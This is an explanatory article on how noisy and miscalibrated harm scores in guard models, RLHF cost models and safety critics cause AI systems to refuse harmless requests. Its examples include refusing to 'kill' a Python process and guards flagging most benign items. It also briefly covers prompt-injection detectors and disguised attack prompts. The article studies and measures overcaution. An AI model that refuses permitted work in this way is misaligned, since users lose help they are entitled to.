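# Noisy harm estimates and excessive caution in AI systems

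## Harm estimators and what counts as excessive caution

Chatbots, robots and other AI systems sometimes refuse a request or avoid an action because it could do harm. Many of them base that choice partly on a numerical estimate of harm. A harm estimator is any model that produces such an estimate for a request, a response or an action. These estimates contain error, and when one is too high, the system may refuse something safe. Researchers call this over-refusal, false refusal or exaggerated safety.

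A standard example comes from programming, where to "kill" a process means to stop a running program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training and false refusals, quotes the reply of a model asked how to kill a process in Python. The model apologised, declined, and added that processes need handling "in a safe and responsible manner", although stopping a program hurts nobody. A user can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model misread a word or followed a very strict policy on violence, so an error of estimation can be mistaken for a choice of values. How often this happens matters because a better estimator would prevent such errors but not the refusals that result from policy, which require a change to the policy itself.

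### From score to action

Very different systems use the same steps. An estimator scores each case, the system compares the score with a threshold, and an action follows.

The steps are easiest to see in a guard model, a classifier that screens an assistant's inputs or outputs and can block them. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes one for Bangla-language assistants. The classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and the system refuses if that probability is 0.43 or higher. Below that, it sends the prompt for review if no class gets a probability above 0.55, and it allows everything else. A second setting, meant for deployment, lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. The system would therefore refuse a prompt that scores 0.40 only under the second setting.

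An AI system can block one model from responding and still answer the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers around the Fable 5 model that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers, the system falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

Harm estimators also work earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an assistant against a learned reward that stands in for human preferences. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a second learned score, a cost model, which should give harmful responses a number above zero and harmless ones a number below it. Training then maximises the expected reward R under a limit on the expected cost C:

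maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. The limit applies to the average cost, and only during training. While the assistant exceeds the limit, a weight on the cost (the Lagrange multiplier) grows, which increases the penalty for harmful responses. The cost model is no longer used when the assistant answers users, but the effects of any errors it made remain in the assistant's weights.

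When the assistant itself refuses, there is no explicit harm score to inspect, so researchers need a stand-in. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used the probability that a reply begins with a typical refusal opener, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately".

The third setting is the reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to do tasks such as steering a robot or choosing a drug dose. Such an agent often has a cost critic, a learned estimate of the future harm that follows from an action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with the more familiar reward critic, which estimates the sum of future rewards. The cost critic estimates the sum of future costs in the same way, giving less weight to those further in the future.

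*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic of this kind to screen the actions of simulated robots. The agent draws an action, and the critic estimates its probability of catastrophic failure. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the agent may take the action. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

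An agent usually cannot decline to act, so its caution has drawbacks that a chatbot's refusal does not. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, built a controller that chooses insulin doses for simulated patients every three minutes. It predicts the near-term risk of each dose and rules out any dose whose risk exceeds a limit the user sets. In their comparison, two other controllers designed for safety reduced the time adults spent with low blood sugar but left them with substantially more high blood sugar, which is the harm that holding back insulin can cause.

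### Counting the errors

Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of four cells. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on guard models, reports a test of a conventional machine-learning classifier on 635 prompts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 383 | 14 | 397 |
| Harmless | 14 | 224 | 238 |
| Total | 397 | 238 | 635 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 383 of 397, or 96.5%. The other 14 are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, 14 of 238, or 5.9%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, 397 of 635, or 62.5%.

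That prevalence suits a test set, but harmful requests to a public assistant would be much rarer. If one request in a thousand were harmful and the classifier's true and false positive rates stayed the same, then among 100,000 requests it would catch about 96 of the 100 harmful ones and flag nearly 5,900 harmless ones. About 98% of its flags would be on harmless requests.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless cases. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) measured this tradeoff by testing guard models on robot instructions that imply harm without stating it. With thresholds that flagged one or two of 71 harmless instructions, the harmful instruction got past the guard and the robot carried it out in 50 to 90% of runs, depending on the guard. Lower thresholds, which flagged seven of the 71, reduced this to between 13 and 62%, but they also flagged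 up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions.

Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless estimator's curve follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A good estimator's curve bends towards the corner where it detects every harmful case and flags no harmless ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

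Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 0.55, 0.45 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags one harmless case. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the system then flags two of the three harmless cases. A guard can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still refuse far too much. Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction between discriminability, which is how far apart the harmful and harmless scores lie, and the criterion, which is how readily the system refuses.

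For the same reason, we learn little by comparing two systems at their existing thresholds. An assistant's refusals give only one point on the ROC plot. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the assistant refused. At those thresholds, monitors that read the assistant's internal activations just before it replied caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the assistant refused 32%.

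### Noise, bias and missing information

A harm score can be wrong at random. For example, an estimator might score five wordings of the same harmless question at 0.2, 0.35, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.3. The average may be about right even though one wording crosses the threshold. Systematic error instead shifts the scores for some class of cases in one direction, and averaging over wordings or collecting more of the same data does not remove it.

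Bharadhwaj and colleagues have a formula in which the two appear side by side. They estimate how often the agent fails from a limited number of samples, which introduces a random error ζ (zeta). They also train the critic to overestimate danger on purpose, by an amount Δ (delta). If χ (chi) is the failure probability they are willing to accept and γ (gamma) is the discount on later events, then with high probability their approximation of the updated agent's chance of failure is at most

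χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ)

The guarantee is looser when harm estimates are noisy and tighter when they overestimate harm. Taking more samples reduces ζ. The estimator overestimates harm by design, and a weight in the training objective controls by how much.

Most systematic error is unintended. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) examined the cost model from *Safe RLHF* and found that it scored some harmless responses as unsafe. In one case, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. That reply scored 0.80, well into the unsafe range. Another reply scored 0.70 even though it was a refusal that warned the user against stealing government data and called the method "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute such scores to alarming words.

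Pandit and colleagues also blame the training method. The cost model learns largely from pairs of responses, where it must rank one as more harmful even if both are fine. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and lead the model to score a safe response as unsafe. Dai and colleagues had included the labels in the training objective to fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the five-response counterexample shows that this can fail. It does not show how often this happens in practice, and Pandit and colleagues were arguing for a cost model of their own. Other work also supports the sensitivity to words. In *COGNIT-Guard*, inserting terms from criminal law into neutral questions raised the false alarms of a general model, not trained for the task, by 84.2%.

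Even a perfect estimator would leave some doubt. Anthropic points out that the same query can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. Suppose one in five people who send a particular request to find flaws in a piece of code intends an attack. The best possible score for that text is then 0.2, which is too high for four of the senders and far too low for the fifth. More training data won't improve the score, because the text doesn't reveal the sender's intent. Information from outside the text can help. Anthropic relies on knowing who is asking when it gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

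The insulin controller has a version of the same problem. Liu and colleagues distinguish the information lost by using only a window of recent readings from the error in estimating risk. A longer window reduces the loss, and more data reduces the error. But neither helps with a meal the patient has just eaten and not reported, because there is no record of it until the sensor detects its effect.

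### When caution is excessive

Where should the threshold sit? That depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a developer holds that answering one harmful request is k times as bad as refusing one harmless request. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, refusing is the better choice once kp exceeds 1 − p. The threshold is therefore

t = 1 / (1 + k)

The system should refuse when the probability of harm is at least 0.1 if k is 9, or at least 0.01 if k is 99. Choosing k is a value judgement, so k can't come from a harm estimator.

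Caution is excessive when the system refuses a request that it would have allowed, under the same stated trade-off, with an accurate estimate, meaning one as good as the available information permits. This happens when the estimated probability is at or above t but p is below it. The system is too permissive when the estimate is below t but p is at or above it. If t is 0.1, the system is right to refuse the request to find flaws in code, for which p is 0.2. Four out of five of those refusals affect harmless people and count as false positives, but none is excessive caution by this definition. Hardly anyone who asks the Python question intends harm, so at that threshold the system would refuse it only because of an error in the estimate.

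A strict policy, correctly applied, is therefore not overcaution, even if users find it annoying. An experiment in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) isolates the effect of policy. A simulated agent, whose movements were slightly random, had to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava. When the permitted probability of failure was 0.05, it took the long way round. When it was 0.2, the agent went straight between the pits. The detour resulted from the threshold the experimenters had chosen.

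In real deployments, a refusal can result from both deliberate policy and estimation error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are "likely benign". Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Its stated reason is that classifiers make mistakes, and a wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. With a more accurate classifier, the same priorities would call for a narrower margin.

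The definition also needs a stated trade-off. Some guard models make at least the rules explicit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that label content according to a written policy, so a tester can hold the policy fixed and check whether the labels follow from it. An ordinary assistant mixes its rules and harm estimates in the same weights, which is why people still disagree about the Python refusals.

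Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced *XSTest*, a suite of safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, and attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts too strongly to particular words. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The models refused more toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless look-alikes also rose, to more than 20%. The researchers attribute this to the models' internal representations of the two kinds of prompt, which are so similar that a training step on one also changes the response to the other. The refusals of harmless prompts are hard to call a policy, since no one had asked for them.

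Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is less willing to blame the training method. He gives early examples of assistants refusing to kill Linux and Python processes, and says such refusals have since become less common. He attributes them to the balance developers wanted between safety and other abilities, and to deployment settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant receives before the user's message). He adds that training runs vary in how closely they hit their target. The same refusal can therefore result from a balance developers chose or from a training run that missed it.

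## How random error in a harm score produces false refusals

Random error in a harm score raises some scores and lowers others, with no overall bias. The effects on refusals usually don't cancel, however, and a noisy guard refuses more harmless requests than a precise one. How many more depends on how developers choose the threshold, and one sensible way of choosing it can make a noisy system more permissive instead.

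### How much scores vary

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured how much the safety scores of seven vision-language models change when a prompt is reworded. They asked each model whether an input was safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings with the same meaning, and recorded the probability of the answer "unsafe". The standard deviation of that probability across wordings of the question for the same input averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. Variation of that size can raise the score of an input that averages 0.35 above a threshold of 0.5. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most.

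A reply's safety score also depends on its wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied six open guard models that score an assistant's replies for safety. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which is on the unsafe side of the 0.5 boundary. They then had a language model paraphrase a large set of replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. This happened for 24 to 83% of replies with an original score between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the guard, but for less than 1% of replies that the guard had scored as clearly safe.

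Replies that looked clearly unsafe were much less stable, with 36 to 75% changing label. A likely reason is that when most replies in a sample are safe, an extreme harm score is often partly due to random error, so it falls when the wording changes.

Assistants' refusals also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, the model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once. Even at temperature 0, which should remove chance, the decision changed for 5 to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small arithmetic differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the model that judged the replies. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted material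 were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The results suggest that noise changes decisions mostly where the rules are unclear, though the experiment does not measure false refusals because all the prompts were harmful.

Random error in a harm score matters for false refusals when it varies unpredictably from one request to another, even if it stays the same from one run to the next. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on fixed lists of items. The models' error rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points across three random seeds, so each model was making nearly the same mistakes every time. A guard with one fixed prompt can have a lot of error that varies between requests and still give each request the same score on every run, so repeating a test will not reveal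 it.

### The Gaussian model

Signal detection theory offers a simple model of these errors. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out its formulas. In the model, the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful cases follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. The discriminability, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In one of the paper's examples, the means are 0 and 2 and the threshold is 0.5, so the system flags 93.3% of the cases it should flag and 30.9% of those it shouldn't.

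Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and let z be the inverse, so that z(0.99) is 2.33. If H is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold. A negative value means the threshold lies below the midpoint, so the system flags readily. In the example, d' is 2 and c is −0.5. The *COGNIT-Guard* classifier described earlier has a d' of 3.4 and a c of −0.1.

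The model also gives the false-positive rate that goes with any detection rate. To catch a share H of the harmful cases, whose mean is d', the system needs a threshold of d' − z(H). The share of harmless cases above that point is

F = Φ(z(H) − d')

Now suppose that the two means are Δ apart and that the estimator adds an independent random error to every score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. (This Δ is a gap between classes and has nothing to do with the deliberate overestimate in the formula from Bharadhwaj and colleagues.) The means stay where they are. Variances add, so each curve now has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), and the same gap amounts to fewer standard deviations:

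d' = Δ / √(1 + σ²)

Noise makes the curves overlap more, and no choice of threshold can undo that. The threshold only determines which kind of error increases.

### Requiring a detection rate

Suppose developers require a guard to catch 99% of harmful requests, and Δ is 5. They choose the threshold using labelled examples, and conformal methods can add a statistical guarantee. The table shows the result at three levels of noise, with the threshold measured from the harmless mean in units of the noise-free spread.

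| Noise σ | d' | Threshold needed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.67 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.40 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.71 | 11% |

The detection rate is 99% in every row, so developers who watched only that number would notice nothing wrong. Only harmless users are worse off because of the noise, since more of their requests are refused.

Most of the increase in false refusals comes from lowering the threshold. If σ is 1 and the threshold stays at 2.67, the guard flags 2.9% of harmless cases and catches 95% of harmful ones. To catch 99% again, the developers have to lower the threshold to 1.71. Harmless cases are much more common around that score, so the false-positive rate rises to 11%. Anthropic deliberately makes the same tradeoff with its safety margin, accepting more false positives to catch more harmful cases.

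Noise in the scores of harmful cases is enough to cause false refusals. The threshold has to be low enough to catch harmful requests that happen to score low, and many harmless requests also score above it. If noise with σ = 1 affected only the harmful cases, the guard would have to flag 4.4% of harmless ones to keep its 99% detection rate. If it affected only the harmless cases, the figure would be 2.9%. Instability found in a test of only harmful prompts is therefore relevant to users who never send them.

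A gap of 5 is also optimistic. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) treated a refusal as a detection and found an average d' of 2.46 across 13 language models whose system prompts asked for direct answers. At that d', a model that refused 99% of unsafe requests would also refuse about 45% of safe ones, although the safe requests in that test looked sensitive.

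These percentages depend on the shape of the curves, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths particularly suspect. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, examined ROC curves from perception experiments and practical diagnosis. Plotted in z units, the ROCs were close to straight lines, as expected from bell curves, but their slopes varied. Equal widths would always give a slope of 1. Figures such as 0.4%, which come from the far tail of a curve, are therefore only illustrations. The direction of the effect is more certain, because independent noise can't improve the best available trade-off between the two errors, whatever the shape of the curves. Anyone who had the clean score could add the noise themselves.

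### Keeping the threshold fixed

Many systems keep the same threshold however noisy the estimator is. Noise then pushes some harmless cases up across the threshold and others down. In the upper tail of the harmless scores, more cases lie just below any given point than just above it, so more of them move up than down. If f is the density of harmless scores and f'(t) is its slope at the threshold t, a small amount of noise increases the share of harmless cases flagged by about

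−(σ²/2) f'(t)

Small symmetric errors with standard deviation σ change the density of scores by about σ²/2 times its second derivative. Adding up that change over all scores above t gives −σ²/2 times the density's slope at t, which is positive where the density is falling. Because σ is squared, doubling a small amount of noise quadruples the effect.

With the threshold at 2.67 and σ at 0.5, the formula predicts that the false-positive rate will rise from 0.37% to 0.75%, though the exact figure is 0.84%. The guard also misses more harmful requests, 1.9% instead of 1%, because more of them lie just above the threshold than just below it.

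The increases in false refusals and misses look similar as percentages, but the numbers of people affected are very different. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this amount of noise adds about 4,600 false refusals and one miss per million requests.

In the Gaussian model, noise cannot push the false-positive rate past 50% if the threshold is fixed above the average harmless score. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B, used as a moderator, flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Noise alone is a poor explanation for the 85%. Either Llama overestimates harm in general or its threshold is, in effect, below the score of a typical harmless item. At such a threshold, the density of harmless scores would be rising, and more noise would reduce false refusals.

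### Minimising expected cost

Developers can also derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors, as in the earlier formula 1/(1 + k). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost given the probability of each class. If C_FP is the cost of a false positive, C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative) and correct decisions cost nothing, the system should block once the probability of harm exceeds

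p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In the earlier notation, k is C_FN/C_FP. Someone who follows the rule will often act on a possibility that is probably false. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* gives the example of a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung who is allergic to the contrast agent needed for the definitive test. Many physicians would start treating that patient if the probability of a clot was 5 to 10%. That threshold implies that they consider a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

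The threshold should also vary with what is at stake. Elkan describes a bank that must approve or decline card payments. Declining gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs it $20 in customer annoyance if the payment is legitimate. Approving earns 2% of a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. With these figures, the bank should decline a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

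Under this rule, noise can make the system block more cases or fewer. A noisy score is weak evidence, so a correctly calculated probability of harm stays close to the prevalence and seldom crosses the threshold p*. The system therefore blocks little if the prevalence is below p* and nearly everything if it is above.

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and the score is too noisy to provide any information, every request has a harm probability of 0.0001. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the blocking threshold p* is about 0.001, so the system blocks nothing. If it is 100,000 times as bad, p* is about 0.00001, so the system blocks everything. The system switches from blocking nothing to blocking everything at a ratio of about 10,000.

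For scores that are noisy but still informative, the Gaussian model gives the best threshold as

d'/2 + (1/d') ln[(1 − π)/(πk)]

where π is the prevalence and the threshold is in standard deviations of the noisy scores above the harmless mean. The next table applies this to the same guard, with Δ = 5 and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

| Noise σ | d' | Harmless flagged, k = 1,000 | Harmful caught, k = 1,000 | Harmless flagged, k = 100,000 | Harmful caught, k = 100,000 |
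|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.15% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.8% | 86.8% | 13% | 99.2% |
| 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6% | 44% | 56% | 98.4% |
| 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 96% | 99.7% |

When a miss counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, increasing the noise makes false refusals rise and then fall, while the detection rate keeps falling. Moderate noise therefore makes the system worse in both respects, and heavy noise leaves it catching little harm but refusing few harmless requests. When a miss counts as 100,000 times as bad, detection hardly changes, and nearly all of the damage is false refusals of harmless users. A developer might well accept that ratio for help with biological weapons, but it would be hard to defend for insults.

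The higher ratio also helps separate the effects of policy from those of error. Without noise, the guard flags 2.1% of harmless cases because of the developer's priorities. When σ is 1, it flags 13%. The extra 11 percentage points come from the estimator's error and count as excessive caution as defined earlier, even though the system made the best decision it could with the score it had.

### When harm is rare

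Most of a guard's flags can be wrong when harm is rare, as the earlier example of one harmful request in a thousand showed. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flags that are correct is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

If a guard detects 99% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, then only about one flag in 100 is correct.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts from the same numbers for a medical test. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring prevalence. Axelsson then considers software that searches computer logs for break-ins at a site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even if the software caught all of those records, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. Catching only 70% of them would lower the share of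 correct alarms from 66% to 58%. But if the software caught them all and the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector.

A security officer who gets too many false alarms may soon learn to ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which investigating every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. When a guard model blocks requests automatically, no officer checks its alarms, so every false alarm reaches a user as a refusal. The developer may not find out unless someone reviews a sample of the blocked requests.

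Noise greatly reduces the share of flags that are correct. For the guard with Δ = 5 and a required detection rate of 99%, one flag in 39 is correct at this prevalence without noise. That falls to about one in 160 when σ is 0.5 and about one in 1,100 when σ is 1. But if a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking 1,100 requests to stop one harmful one is still justified.

Developers can also build the wrong prevalence into the score. Test sets are often balanced, and about half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one prevalence to another, assuming that harmful cases look the same at both prevalences and so do harmless ones. A harm probability of 0.99 that is correct when half of all cases are harmful becomes about 0.01 when one in 10,000 is. A system that compared uncorrected scores with p* would refuse far too often,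 even if the scores ranked requests as well as possible.

### Averaging the noise away

Averaging reduces random error but not bias. If a system averages n scores with independent errors, the noise variance falls from σ² to σ²/n. The guard that flagged 11% of harmless cases at σ = 1 would flag 2.3% if it averaged three scores and 0.6% if it averaged 15, with detection still at 99%.

Real scores improve less than this because their errors are not independent, and averaging can't remove mistakes that a model makes under every wording. When Weng and colleagues averaged their 15 wordings, the average estimated probabilities better than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, as measured by a standard penalty for confident mistakes. But when they set thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe inputs, the average caught 29.7% of unsafe inputs on the benchmark used to set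 the thresholds, while a single wording chosen for detection caught 30.7%.

Pinneri and Louizos tried to remove the noise by training guards to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. When the target was the plain average of the paraphrases' scores, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate test fell by roughly 1%. They got better results with a target that followed the main cluster of scores and leaned slightly towards "unsafe" when the scores were evenly spread. This made the guards more consistent and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average.

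The improvement did not carry over fully to styles absent from the training data. Pinneri and Louizos also tested replies rewritten in such styles, including legalese and pirate talk. Among replies that each guard rated clearly safe, the share with at least one rewrite labelled unsafe rose after training from 6% to 10% for LLaMA Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

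## Miscalibrated scores and what recalibration can repair

A threshold such as 1/(1 + k) makes sense only if the harm score is a real probability. Scores like this are called calibrated, and a fifth of the cases they score at 0.2 are harmful. If only one in twenty of the requests that a guard scores at 0.2 is harmful, a developer with a threshold of 0.1 will refuse them all, even though their true probability of harm, 0.05, is below the threshold. Developers can often fix this easily by rescaling the scores. But rescaling doesn't make the guard better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and the most common method changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

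### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram compares scores with outcomes. Testers sort labelled cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the share of harmful cases in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated estimator's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the estimator overestimates harm.

Most studies of guards plot confidence instead, which is the probability the model gives to the label it chose. A harm score of 0.9 and a harm score of 0.1 both count as a confidence of 0.9, the first in "unsafe" and the second in "safe". The diagram then compares confidence with accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces it to one number, the average gap between the two:

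ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a guard labels 60 cases with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% of them right, and labels 40 cases with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A guard can have an ECE of zero and still overestimate harm at every score. Suppose a guard scores 500 cases at 0.9 and 500 at 0.1, and that 100 of the high-scoring cases and all of the low-scoring ones are harmless. The guard is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, which matches its 90% confidence in each verdict, so its ECE is zero. But both scores are too high, because the true rates of harm are 80% and 0%. The guard is too confident when it predicts harm and not confident enough when it predicts no harm, and the two errors cancel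 in the ECE. It flags 100 of the 600 harmless cases and misses no harmful ones.

An average calibration error can also hide large errors on a rare class. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an assistant in text the assistant reads, such as an email. One detector had an ECE of 0.062 on a mixture of attacks and harmless documents, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N cases can add at most m/N to the pooled ECE. The mixture held 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so scoring every attack at zero would add only about 60/838, or 0.07. Pooled ECE can hide false alarms in the same way when a test set contains few harmless cases.

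Separate figures for each class need care too, because even a perfectly calibrated estimator does not get zero on them. In the earlier example, one in five people who ask for flaws in a piece of code intends an attack, so the correct score is 0.2. Among the attackers alone, that score looks wrong by 0.8. Separate figures can show which way an estimator errs, but a high figure does not prove miscalibration.

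### Correcting for prevalence

Scores calibrated on a test set are too high where harm is rarer, and Elkan's formula for correcting them follows from Bayes' theorem. Let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common this kind of text is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If the prevalence in the training data is π₀, a calibrated score s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = L × π₀ / (1 − π₀)

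In use, the prevalence is π₁ and the correct probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = L × π₁ / (1 − π₁)

If harmful requests look the same in both settings, and harmless ones do too, L is the same in both equations. Dividing the second by the first removes it:

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A classifier trained on data that was half harmful gives a request a score of 0.9, but it is being used where 1% of requests are harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds of harm were 1 to 1 in the training data and are 1 to 99 in use, so the corrected odds for this request are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

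Without the correction, the guard refuses as if its developers considered misses much worse than they do. Suppose they consider a miss 9 times as bad as a false refusal, so they set the guard to refuse at a score of 0.1. At a prevalence of 1%, an uncorrected score of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.1%. Refusing at that probability would make sense only if they considered a miss 891 times as bad as a false refusal.

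The correction requires the prevalence of harmful requests, and developers often don't have a reliable figure. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for testing guards at a threshold of 0.5. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, would be easy to correct. It estimates L, the ratio of the text's probability if it is unsafe to its probability if it is safe, and then assumes that both classes are equally common. Measuring the real prevalence takes a large labelled sample, because if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one harmful request.

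### How well calibrated guards are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024; not the group behind the insulin controller) published the first broad survey, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guards on twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying replies, at 11.4%. Several guards gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence.

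The averages hide large differences between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another set made up of harmful requests. A model can also classify prompts accurately and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts disguised to get past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, but its ECE was 34.9%.

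Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on blank text. When the prompt was a single space, one version of Aegis Guard gave it a 71% probability of being unsafe, while WildGuard gave it 0.5%. They then had three versions of Llama Guard rate assistant replies that had been replaced with a space. The average probability of "unsafe" was about 37% after safe prompts and between 71 and 84% after unsafe ones, even though a blank reply is harmless. A guard that makes this mistake may block an assistant's harmless answer, or even its refusal, because of what the user asked.

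Hu provides the clearest evidence on the direction of errors. The *Safety-Flag* benchmark draws about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven older benchmarks. These cover harmful replies, safe prompts with alarming words, everyday moral judgements, disguised attacks, general content safety, offensive dialogue and hostility towards groups. Each model chose between A, to flag the item, and B, not to flag it, and Hu computed the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters.

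| Model | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE | ECE on harmful items | ECE on harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |

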